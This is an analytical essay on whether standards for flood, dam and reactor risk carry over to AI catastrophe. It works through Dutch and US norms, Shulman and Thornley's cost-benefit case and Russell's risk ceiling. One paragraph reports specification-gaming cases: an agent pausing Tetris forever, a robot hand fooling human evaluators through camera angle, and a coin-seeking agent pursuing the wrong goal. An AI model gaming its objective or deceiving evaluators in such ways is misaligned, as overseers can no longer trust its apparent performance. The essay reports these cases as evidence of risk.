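# Does the willingness to pay for protection against floods, dam failures and reactor accidents carry over to AI catastrophe?

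## Protection standards for floods, dams and reactors, and the argument from them to AI

Rich countries spend a great deal to make rare disasters rarer. Engineers design sea dikes, dams and nuclear power stations so that they should fail, on average, only once in thousands or even millions of years, and governments have written such figures into laws and agency guidelines. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use these figures as a guide to AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI systems kill very large numbers of people or do lasting harm to society, whether through misuse or because people lose control of them. They argue that a country that spends this much on flood protection should spend at a similar rate to prevent a disaster that could be far worse, or require similarly low odds of it. Critics reply that AI differs from floods, dams and reactors in ways that make the comparison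 invalid. The dispute depends partly on what the existing standards are, and writers on AI sometimes quote them loosely.

### The Dutch sea defences

Much of the western Netherlands lies below sea level, and several million people live in central Holland, the low country between Rotterdam, The Hague and Amsterdam. After the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch state adopted numerical norms for its dikes. The old norm usually quoted for central Holland required the sea defences to withstand a water level with an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. An annual exceedance probability is the chance that an event of a given size or larger occurs in any one year. A 1-in-10,000 water level can therefore arrive as soon as next winter, and somebody who lives behind the dike for 80 years has a chance of about 0.8 per cent of seeing one.

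An exceedance probability is the chance that the water rises above a given level, regardless of whether the dike holds. A dike can fail below that level, for instance when water seeps underneath and carries off the sand, or hold above it. In 2017 the Netherlands adopted a norm that accounts for both the water level and the dike's strength. An official question-and-answer paper, *Vragen rondom Implementatie Nieuwe Normering* (2016), describes this as a change from an exceedance probability to a flooding probability. The amending act, *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (Staatsblad, 2016), defines the new quantity as the chance that a stretch of dike stops holding back water and the land behind it floods so badly that people die or the economic damage is substantial. A norm of 1 in 10,000 therefore means something different under the new system than it did under the old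 one.

The preamble to the act sets the same minimum standard for everyone behind a primary flood defence, which is that their chance of dying in a flood must be no greater than 1 in 100,000 per year. STOWA, the Dutch foundation for applied water research, explains that planners calculate this chance for a person at a particular place and allow for evacuation. This limit on individual risk is then used to set a standard for the dike. If a flood would kill 1 in 100 of the people who live at some spot, a flooding probability of 1 in 1,000 per year meets the limit.

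Central Holland has much stricter norms than that. The Staatsblad lists two figures for each stretch of dike. One is a signal value, and the dike's manager must tell the minister when the flooding probability rises above it. The other is a lower limit, the highest flooding probability for which engineers may design the dike. For the ten stretches around central Holland, the signal values run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year, and the lower limits from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. Seven of the ten have a signal value of 1 in 30,000, at which the individual ceiling would hold even if a flood killed three in ten residents. So the ceiling cannot explain why these norms are so strict. According to the background study, *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (2016), planners gave extra protection where a flood could kill large groups of people, do great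 economic damage or knock out vital infrastructure. Along much of the Maas in Limburg, where less is at stake, the signal value is only 1 in 300.

The strictest Dutch flood protection standard, 1 in 1,000,000 per year, applies to a stretch of about a kilometre at Borssele in Zeeland. A nuclear power station stands behind it, and the analysts took the station into account, according to the background study. The Netherlands carried the 2017 values unchanged into the new decree when it rewrote its environmental law (Staatscourant, 2022).

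### Dams and reactors in the United States

The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states whose failure could cost lives or do serious damage. The agency first issued interim risk guidelines in April 1997, according to an earlier Bureau of Reclamation document. The current version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), has three thresholds. Above them the case for acting, or at least for studying the dam more closely, grows stronger:

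- a probability of failure of 1 in 10,000 per year;
- an expected loss of 0.001 lives per year, where the expected loss is the probability of failure times the number of people whom the failure would kill;
- a floor at a failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000 per year, below which the agency sees little point in going.

If a dam's failure would kill up to 10 people, the agency's limit on failure probability applies. Above 10 deaths, its limit on expected loss applies instead, so a dam whose failure would kill 100 people should have no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing per year, and one that would kill 1,000 people no more than 1 in 1,000,000. The limit stays at 1 in 1,000,000 for dams that would kill more people than that. A dam that would kill 10,000 people could therefore meet the standard with an expected loss of 0.01 lives a year, ten times the limit for dams that would kill between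 10 and 1,000 people.

Reclamation defends the floor on economic grounds. Past some point extra money buys hardly any safety, and very safe dams would compete for funds with dams ten or a hundred times more likely to fail. Its engineers should still reduce risk further until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking measures that are feasible and worth their cost. The case for such measures is stronger when more lives are at stake. The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 can be defended by comparing it with the ordinary risk of death. About 2.85 million of 328 million US residents died in 2019, so an average resident's chance of dying from any cause in a year is about 0.009, or some 90 times the threshold. A dam near the threshold adds comparatively little to that risk.

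Nobody can read the failure probability of a particular dam off a table of past failures, so engineers build it up by probabilistic risk assessment: they estimate the chance of a disaster by combining the chances of the component failures that lead to it. Reclamation's own example begins with water seeping through fractured granite beside a dam. The reservoir rises to a critical level, the seepage starts to wash out the base of the embankment, no layer of filtering material stops it, attempts to intervene fail, and the crest collapses. The team estimates the chance of each event given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

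P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(Eₙ given all the earlier events)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reservoir reaches the critical level one year in 50, erosion then begins one time in 10, it continues unchecked half the time, and intervention fails one time in 10. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year. If the flood would kill 10 people, the expected loss is 0.001 lives per year, which puts the dam exactly on the line. Many of the numbers in real calculations of this sort are expert judgements.

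Reclamation also limits its thresholds to its own dams and mission, and it expressly disclaims any view of what risk society accepts or ought to accept. An engineer can argue that a dam above the threshold needs no work for now, or that a dam below it does. Presenting the 0.001 figure as the American public's judgment of tolerable risk therefore goes beyond what the agency claims.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1986. Its August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces them from the first drafts. The two qualitative goals are that people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or below that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Two health objectives quantify these goals. For an average person within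 a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

These objectives are awkward to apply to a single plant, so the NRC works with subsidiary targets. Core damage, in which the reactor loses its cooling and the fuel is severely damaged, should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of core damage each year. In 1997 the staff added a figure of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated, which they described as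 a surrogate for the health objective on prompt deaths (NRC, 1997).

The 1986 policy also proposed a third number, 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year for any "large release", but didn't define a large release. The staff tried for years to find a definition, and concluded in 1993 that any workable one would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to stand for. The commissioners let them stop. Yet Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of AI with other dangerous industries for the International Center for Future Generations, say the NRC requires operators to show that they meet both 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 1,000,000 for a large release. On the NRC's own account, neither figure is a requirement. The commissioners wrote in 1990 that they did not want the subsidiary objectives imposed as requirements,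 and that estimates from probabilistic risk assessment were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Ten years later, during work on a revision that they eventually abandoned, they told the staff to spell out that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Operators must comply with detailed regulations and with a legal duty of "adequate protection", which has never had a numerical definition.

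The American and Dutch standards differ on how much risk one person may face. At Reclamation's threshold, someone certain to die if a dam failed would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times the Dutch ceiling for floods. If other accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year, the NRC's objective for prompt death works out to 1 in 2,000,000 per year, 200 times stricter than the dam threshold. Part of the gap arises because the standards measure different things, but much of it is a real difference in strictness. A writer who wants to hold AI to "the standard for engineered hazards" therefore has to choose one of them.

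### What a smaller risk is worth

All of these standards set ceilings on probability, which don't determine how much money to spend. To decide that, economists use willingness to pay, the most that a person or society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's guidelines on dam risk (FERC 2020) use the term more narrowly, for willingness to pay to prevent a statistical fatality, which is one expected death among people whom nobody can identify in advance.

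The value of a statistical life is the willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. US agencies use roughly 10 million dollars or more. The value doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death, though the phrase misleads many people. Suppose that each of a million people would pay 100 dollars a year to lower their yearly risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Dividing 100 dollars by 1/100,000 gives 10 million dollars per statistical life. Together they would pay 100 million dollars a year for a measure expected to prevent 10 deaths a year. On this reckoning, the measure is worth having only if it costs less than that.

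The amount worth spending on protection depends on how much it reduces the risk. The size of the risk matters only because it limits how large that reduction can be. Reclamation gives the example of rebuilding an entire spillway to lower a dam's annual probability of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, which it would reject as grossly disproportionate. Even if a failure would kill 1,000 people, the rebuilding would prevent an expected 0.0001 deaths a year, a benefit worth $1,000 a year.

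A price per life and a ceiling on probability can also justify different amounts of spending. Reclamation's threshold is an expected loss of 0.001 lives a year, which is worth 10,000 dollars a year at 10 million dollars per life. Making a dam at the threshold perfectly safe could save no more than that in lives, which would cover little of the cost of a new spillway. Counting flooded property and lost water supplies would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. Still, an agency that takes such a threshold seriously will probably spend more per life on some dams than the usual value, and applying the threshold to AI means accepting that higher price too.

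In 1980 the committee of experts that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed an explicit price, under which operators would pay for further safety measures up to 1 million dollars for each delayed cancer death averted and 5 million for each early death. The committee wanted deaths in one large accident to count for more than the same number spread over many small ones, and suggested a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is read as an exponent on the death toll, as is usual, 1,000 early deaths in a single accident count as about 4,000. The committee also remarked that society might be willing to spend more on reactor safety than on many other things, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that people pay the same price for safety everywhere. The final policy of 1986 left out the cost-benefit criterion. Under a separate rule, however, when the NRC wants an existing plant to go beyond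 adequate protection, the improvement must be substantial and must justify its cost.

### The transfer argument

The transfer argument is the inference from what societies pay or tolerate for engineered hazards to what they should pay or tolerate for AI. It comes in two versions, and they need different premises. The spending transfer carries over the money paid per unit of expected loss avoided:

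1. Rich societies will pay up to a certain sum for each unit of expected loss that they avoid from floods, dams and reactors.
2. The sum reflects how much people value their lives and property, whatever the source of the danger.
3. People can estimate, at least roughly, how far a given measure would lower the expected loss from an AI catastrophe.

Therefore societies should be willing to pay for measures against AI catastrophe at the same rate.

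The tolerance transfer carries over the highest probability of disaster that is allowed:

4. Rich societies put a ceiling on the probability of disaster from engineered hazards, and lower the ceiling as the possible death toll rises.
5. The ceiling reflects how much danger the public should have to live with, whatever its source.
6. An AI catastrophe would kill at least as many people as the disasters that the existing ceilings cover.
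7. People can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to see that it lies above the ceiling.

Therefore developers or governments should bring the probability down to the ceiling, or hold the systems back until they can.

Behrens and Özcan argue for a moderate form of the tolerance transfer. They want governments to define acceptable risk for AI and developers to prove that they meet it, as in nuclear power and aviation, though they grant that no other sector resembles AI in all its key features. The tolerance transfer differs most clearly from the spending transfer when nobody knows a protective measure that works. The amount worth paying for protection then falls to zero under the spending transfer, however large the danger, while the tolerance transfer still implies holding the system back.

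Each version of the argument has some trouble with the standards themselves, even before it is applied to AI. Premise 1 refers to a single sum, but the committee's 1980 proposal set two prices for two kinds of death in the same accident. Premise 4 is true of Reclamation's dams only up to 1,000 deaths, where the ceiling stops falling. A supporter of the tolerance transfer can answer that it stops there because money and useful options are limited, and that nobody at Reclamation thinks a disaster with more deaths is more acceptable. That is a fair answer, but it means the ceiling reflects the cost of protection as well as what the public should have to live with, so premise 5 is not quite right.

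Critics of the transfer argument point to four differences between AI and the older hazards. The lack of any record of AI catastrophes, and of a settled theory of how one would come about, affects the estimates in premises 3 and 7. If we don't know whether a measure lowers the risk by a tenth or not at all, we have no figure to multiply by 10 million dollars. We also can't check whether the risk is below a ceiling if we can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000. This objection doesn't affect the values in premises 2 and 5, since people may care just as much about dying from a cause they cannot quantify.

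An AI catastrophe could cause global harm, which makes premise 2 harder to defend. The Dutch pay for dikes that keep their own land dry, but a country that pays to prevent an AI catastrophe would mostly be protecting foreigners. The global scale seems to strengthen premise 6. It also puts the comparison far outside the range of the existing ceilings, because Reclamation's line is flat from 1,000 deaths upwards and is no guide to treating a toll in the millions or billions.

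The speed at which AI changes matters to premise 3, because a safety measure may work on this year's systems and do nothing for the next. It also makes the units of premise 4 harder to apply. Dutch and American ceilings are rates per year for dangers that recur every year. If AI is instead a transition risk, a danger people face once during a period of change, a yearly rate has no obvious counterpart. A single transition with a 1 per cent chance of disaster carries about as much risk as a century at 1 in 10,000 per year, but it is debatable whether a society that accepts the yearly risk should also accept the one-time risk.

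The last difference, that companies create the hazard, affects the conclusions but not the estimates. A premise about what societies will pay for protection does not settle whether taxpayers or AI developers should pay. The comparison cases also differ in where the hazard comes from. A storm surge is natural, and the Dutch can only defend themselves against it or move away. Dams and reactors are hazards that people create, and Borssele, with a nuclear power station beside the sea, faces both kinds. Man-made hazards can also be reduced or avoided at the source, because a dam's owner can draw down the reservoir and a regulator can refuse a licence.

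## The case that the willingness to pay carries over

People trade money against small changes in their chance of dying when they buy smoke alarms, bicycle helmets and cars with airbags, or ask for higher wages to do dangerous work. The argument for shifting spending towards AI risk starts from these choices. A person who would pay 100 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of drowning has little reason to pay much less to avoid the same chance of dying because of an AI system. A government that spends heavily on flood protection and very little on preventing AI catastrophe could then protect its citizens better by shifting some of the money, provided that the money reduces the AI risk.

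Gowers (2026) gives a very short version of this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He is a mathematician who had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a project of the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. He writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the work is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, or 0.1 per cent of everyone alive. But he gives no price for a life and no cost for the work, so the figure would be of little use to a finance ministry.

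### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for transport and environmental rules. It leaves future people out of its argument, although it was written for a book on longtermism, whose supporters are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future should go well. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not follow this argument, because doing so would impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk.

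They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To show that the danger is serious, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these come to about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. On these figures, an average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. The cost-benefit calculation, however, uses the amount by which a set of measures would lower the risk, not this 1 per cent. Ord's estimates only have to be high enough for a reduction of that size to be possible.

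Shulman and Thornley project that their package of measures would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
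3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At 7 million dollars per statistical life, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
5. The benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade, while the government pays at the start. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years brings the value down to 646 billion dollars.

In one line:

0.00055 × 330,000,000 × $7,000,000 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

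So the package's benefits exceed its costs by almost 250 billion dollars. It would cost about 1,200 dollars per American, for a reduction in risk worth nearly 2,000 dollars.

Several of these inputs come from data or official practice. The population comes from the census. Economists working for US agencies infer the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay workers get for risky jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million is about the bottom of its range. The 7 per cent discount rate is the higher of two that the federal office overseeing regulation told agencies to use. The 5/9 follows from the definition of a global catastrophe and the assumption that Americans would be no safer than anyone else.

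The cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more detail than a chapter can hold. Their own best guess is 0.5 percentage points. If we combine that guess with the Department's main value of life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit rises to about 8 trillion dollars, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the rise comes from the guess, which multiplies the benefit by 5, while the two official figures together multiply it by about 2.5. In the cautious version, the package costs more than it is worth if the real cut is smaller than about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little margin below the assumed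 0.1.

The margin is even narrower when the benefit is valued using a measure from health economics. If a year of healthy life is worth 100,000 dollars, the benefit is 412 billion dollars, barely more than the cost. At 50,000 dollars, a figure American analysts often cite, the benefit would be half that, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would still pass.

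Since the price comes largely from wages, the calculation doesn't depend on dikes or dams, and it isn't affected by the different prices per life that safety standards imply for different structures. It also doesn't require an estimate of what anyone would pay to avert the end of the world. Economists usually price a reduction of about 1 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of death, and the package would give each American a reduction of about 1 in 18,000 a year. Deciding whether to buy it is therefore a choice of about the same size as deciding whether to take a riskier job, and I think economists would consider this the best feature of the argument.

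The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended valuing the prevention of cancer deaths more highly than that of accidental deaths, because cancer tends to be a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues. They also leave out smaller catastrophes and deaths abroad, and counting these would increase the benefit. Even if the government counts only Americans alive today, who would receive about 80 per cent of the life-years saved, the benefit is 517 billion dollars, which still exceeds the cost.

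### How little of the package is for AI

The projected costs divide up like this:

| Measures | Cost over ten years (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Federal biodefence plans, from the 2023 budget request | 176.4 |
| A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to 10 |
| AI safety research and governance | up to 10 |
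| **Total** | **319.6** |

About 3 per cent of the money goes to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. The 400 billion dollars is therefore a poor guide to what the United States should pay for AI safety. The AI money would fund research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, on what happens inside them, and on rules and institutions for their development. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than 100 million dollars a year, so even this small share would increase it at least tenfold.

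They don't divide the cut of 0.1 percentage points among the three hazards, so it is unclear how much of it would come from the AI measures. On the same cautious inputs, 10 billion dollars would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's 10 per cent per century is about 1 per cent per decade, so the AI measures would need to remove roughly one part in 700 of the AI risk. That requirement is very low, which is the best reason to think that carrying over the willingness to pay supports a much larger AI safety budget. But whether any particular research programme meets it depends on what the research would achieve, which can't be inferred from a high estimate of the danger. The economist Charles Jones has modelled spending on AI risk by itself, treating the effectiveness of that spending as an explicit unknown.

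### The objection that it has never happened

Shulman and Thornley concede that no global catastrophe, as they define it, has ever occurred, so nobody can estimate its probability from how often it has happened. They answer that estimates can instead draw on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models that extrapolate from smaller events, and trends such as the growth of AI capabilities. They add that the estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value.

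Shulman and Thornley describe the estimates for AI as the most speculative of the three. Their evidence mostly concerns how a disaster could happen. In one experiment, a system learned to pause the game Tetris forever so as not to lose. In another, a simulated robot hand used the camera angle to fool human evaluators. A third system, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, kept going right when its developers moved the coin. Such cases show that developers can fail to give a system the goal they intended, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the same failure in a far more capable system could be disastrous. The cases don't yield a probability, so they rely on people's judgements for one. They warn in a footnote that machine learning researchers in one earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the question changed slightly.

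The reply works well for the size of the risk, because there is room for a worthwhile reduction whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 1 per cent or 0.2 per cent. It works less well for the size of the reduction, because measures could achieve nothing even if the risk is high.

Their answer is strongest for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth 32 billion dollars a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in the package cost. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. They can therefore use the observed frequency of a smaller disaster to defend the biological part of the package, which makes up about 94 per cent of its itemised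 cost. They offer no comparable record for AI, so they have to justify the 10 billion dollars for AI with the forecasts.

### Russell's ceiling on the risk of extinction

We can apply the level of risk people tolerate elsewhere to AI without estimating what safety spending achieves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives an everyday example in which Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept those odds for a plane, a drug or a reactor.

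Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, bases the acceptable risk from AI on the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he put the acceptable chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10 million per year. Because extinction is far worse, he argued, its acceptable chance "has got to be one in 100 million [to] one in a billion". Heads of AI companies have estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Russell concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

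Two months later in New Delhi, Russell said "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Much of the gap between the two statements may come from using a total probability in one and a yearly probability in the other. A total probability of 10 per cent is 10 million times the ceiling of 1 in 100 million. Spread over a century, it is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 100,000 times the ceiling. The yearly comparison is fairer because the ceiling is a yearly rate, and it still puts the risk from AI far above the ceiling.

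The meltdown figure is a bigger problem. In New Delhi, Russell attributed the 1 in 10 million to European nuclear plants, while Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports him using 1 in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's target for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is a thousand times looser than 1 in 10 million, and its target for a large early release is a hundred times looser. If Russell started from the core damage target and still required extinction to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, his ceiling would rise to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

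That step isn't derived from anything, though, and it looks much too small if tolerance should fall in proportion to the number of deaths. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell told Gilman that Chernobyl killed around 4,000 people. Extinction would kill about two million times as many. Dividing even the loose American target by two million gives a ceiling of 1 in 20 billion per year, well below anything Russell has asked for. His thousandfold discrepancy over meltdowns therefore matters less than how quickly tolerance should fall as the death toll rises, which the nuclear comparison can't settle.

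Russell has also defended the number without comparing AI to reactors. In pre-trial testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The nuclear regulator also works from a background risk, but wants reactors to add no more than a thousandth of it. Russell's standard would let AI double it. People live with the risk from asteroids because they have no choice, which is a weak reason to accept an equal risk from a product.

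Russell once went further, telling Handelsblatt (2026) that regulation is effective only if compliance brings the risk down to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be zero. His interviewer objected that nobody insists on zero risk from weapons, and Russell granted the point. A literal zero would rule out any system that could conceivably cause extinction, since no engineer can prove that a failure is impossible. The numerical ceiling at least sets a standard that a developer could show it has met. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that in September 2026 Russell described the requirement as a "barrier across the track", which a developer passes only after showing that the system has the necessary safety properties.

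### Thresholds in other industries

The tolerance transfer looks stronger when it draws on a range of cases rather than on reactors alone. The standards come in different units, so the last column of the table converts each to a rough yearly rate, assuming a 70-year lifetime and 3,000 flying hours a year for an airliner.

| Hazard | Standard as written | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Structural failure of a US road bridge | 1 in 4,300 over 75 years | 1 in 320,000 |
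| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 330,000 |
| Cancer from US industrial air pollutants, most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 1 in 700,000 |
| Cancer from an impurity in a medicine | 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime | 1 in 7 million |
| Cancer from US industrial air pollutants, aim for the wider public | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | 1 in 70 million |

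These figures are hard to compare directly because the airliner standard applies to each type of system failure, and the cancer standards limit one source of exposure at a time. But even the loosest is about 300 times stricter than a 10 per cent chance of disaster spread over a century, and the standards come from fields with little in common. When engineers found in 1978 that the Citicorp tower in New York had roughly a 1 in 16 chance of collapse each year, the owner had the joints welded within months.

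All of the yearly rates in the table are also looser than Russell's 1 in 100 million, some by a factor of several hundred. So the standards support a strict limit on AI, but justifying his figure also requires assuming that a risk to everyone at once calls for a lower limit than a risk to one person or one building. Specialists distinguish between these kinds of risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines individual risk as the annual probability that a single person dies, and societal risk as the probability of an event with many deaths.

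A supporter of applying existing risk limits to AI can make much of the case from individual risk alone. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The Dutch limit on a person's risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 100,000 per year. If Ord's estimate of 10 per cent per century is right, AI exposes everyone to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is a hundred times the Dutch limit and ten times the Bureau of Reclamation's looser threshold for dams. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey question set no time limit and covered outcomes that people might survive, but if all of that 5 per cent were extinction within a century, the yearly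 risk would be 50 times the Dutch limit.

This argument depends on neither reactors nor Russell's ceiling, but it holds only if the estimates are right to within a factor of 50 or 100. Some researchers think they are further off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as putting the probability below 0.01 per cent. Spread over a century, 0.01 per cent is 1 in 1,000,000 per year, which is a tenth of the Dutch limit but a hundred times Russell's ceiling.

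### When a ceiling and a cost-benefit test disagree

Both versions of the argument recommend more safety measures when the measures are cheap and the risk is high, but their recommendations differ once the measures become expensive. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an intervention that costs 1 trillion dollars and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious figures, this is too expensive for the United States acting alone, so the country should decline it and accept the risk. Under a ceiling, if the risk is above the limit, those responsible would have to reduce it or give up the activity, whatever the cost.

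Suppose that all of the 400-billion-dollar package's effect fell on AI, and that Ord's estimate is right. The risk of an AI catastrophe this decade would drop from about 1.05 to 0.95 per cent. This package, too, would pass its cost-benefit test comfortably, but the remaining annual risk would be some 95,000 times Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million.

Cost-benefit analysis can also justify drastic action. At 646 billion dollars for each 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, removing the whole AI risk for a decade would be worth about 6.8 trillion dollars to Americans. If the only way to remove it were to halt the development of advanced AI, a halt would pass the test only if it cost less than this. The costs would include any growth and medical progress that AI would have brought. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes such gains into account by asking what probability of extinction a benevolent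 planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. Unlike Russell's limit, a limit set this way changes with the expected benefits of AI.

The conflict would persist even if AI became much safer. Suppose developers had cut the yearly probability of extinction to 1 in 1,000,000. Cutting it further to 1 in 100 million would save about 327 American lives a year in expectation, worth 2.3 billion dollars at 7 million each. If the extra safeguards cost 50 billion dollars a year, they would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives, but Russell's ceiling would still require them. At 1 in 100 million, the remaining risk would be 3.3 expected American deaths a year. Removing it for 10 million dollars would pass the cost-benefit test, although the ceiling wouldn't require it.

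A supporter of cost-benefit analysis will say that money spent on meeting a fixed ceiling could save more lives elsewhere, for instance on the pandemic measures that make up most of Shulman and Thornley's package. Shulman and Thornley also object to basing policy on longtermism because it would burden living people without limit for very small reductions in risk, and voters would refuse. A ceiling of 1 in 100 million could have the same effect if it proved expensive to meet. A supporter of the ceiling can reply that the cost-benefit test only works when somebody knows what a measure would achieve, and that for AI the crucial figure of 0.1 percentage points is a guess. They can add that a developer who can't say how far its safeguards lower the risk shouldn't ask the public to accept the remaining risk.

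## The case that it does not, and the case that only the duty carries over

Shulman and Thornley's package and Russell's ceiling both depend on estimates of the danger from AI, and nobody has a good way to check those estimates. Some critics conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on the estimates at all. Others reject the borrowed prices and ceilings but want to keep a rule from the nuclear and aviation industries. Under that rule, a public authority decides how much danger is tolerable, and the company has to show that its product stays within the limit.

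### Probabilities that a government can't explain

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government needs more than a probability estimate before it imposes burdens on people. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore them. But people can't ignore a government that acts on a forecast, so it owes them an explanation, which the forecaster has to supply. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Many companies and researchers benefit from these models, and a government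 would have to explain to them why a speculative danger justifies giving them up.

This principle weakens the case for carrying over a ceiling on risk more than the case for carrying over spending. A ceiling could stop companies from building their products at all. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety comes to about $30 per American over ten years, and governments often spend similar amounts on research that may produce nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that explanation matters most when a policy is costly and the costs fall unevenly.

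Forecasters can explain a probability by pointing to a set of past cases, called a reference class. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the frequency of accidents among all drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent 20 years studying forecasters, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of one, which are the main unknowns.

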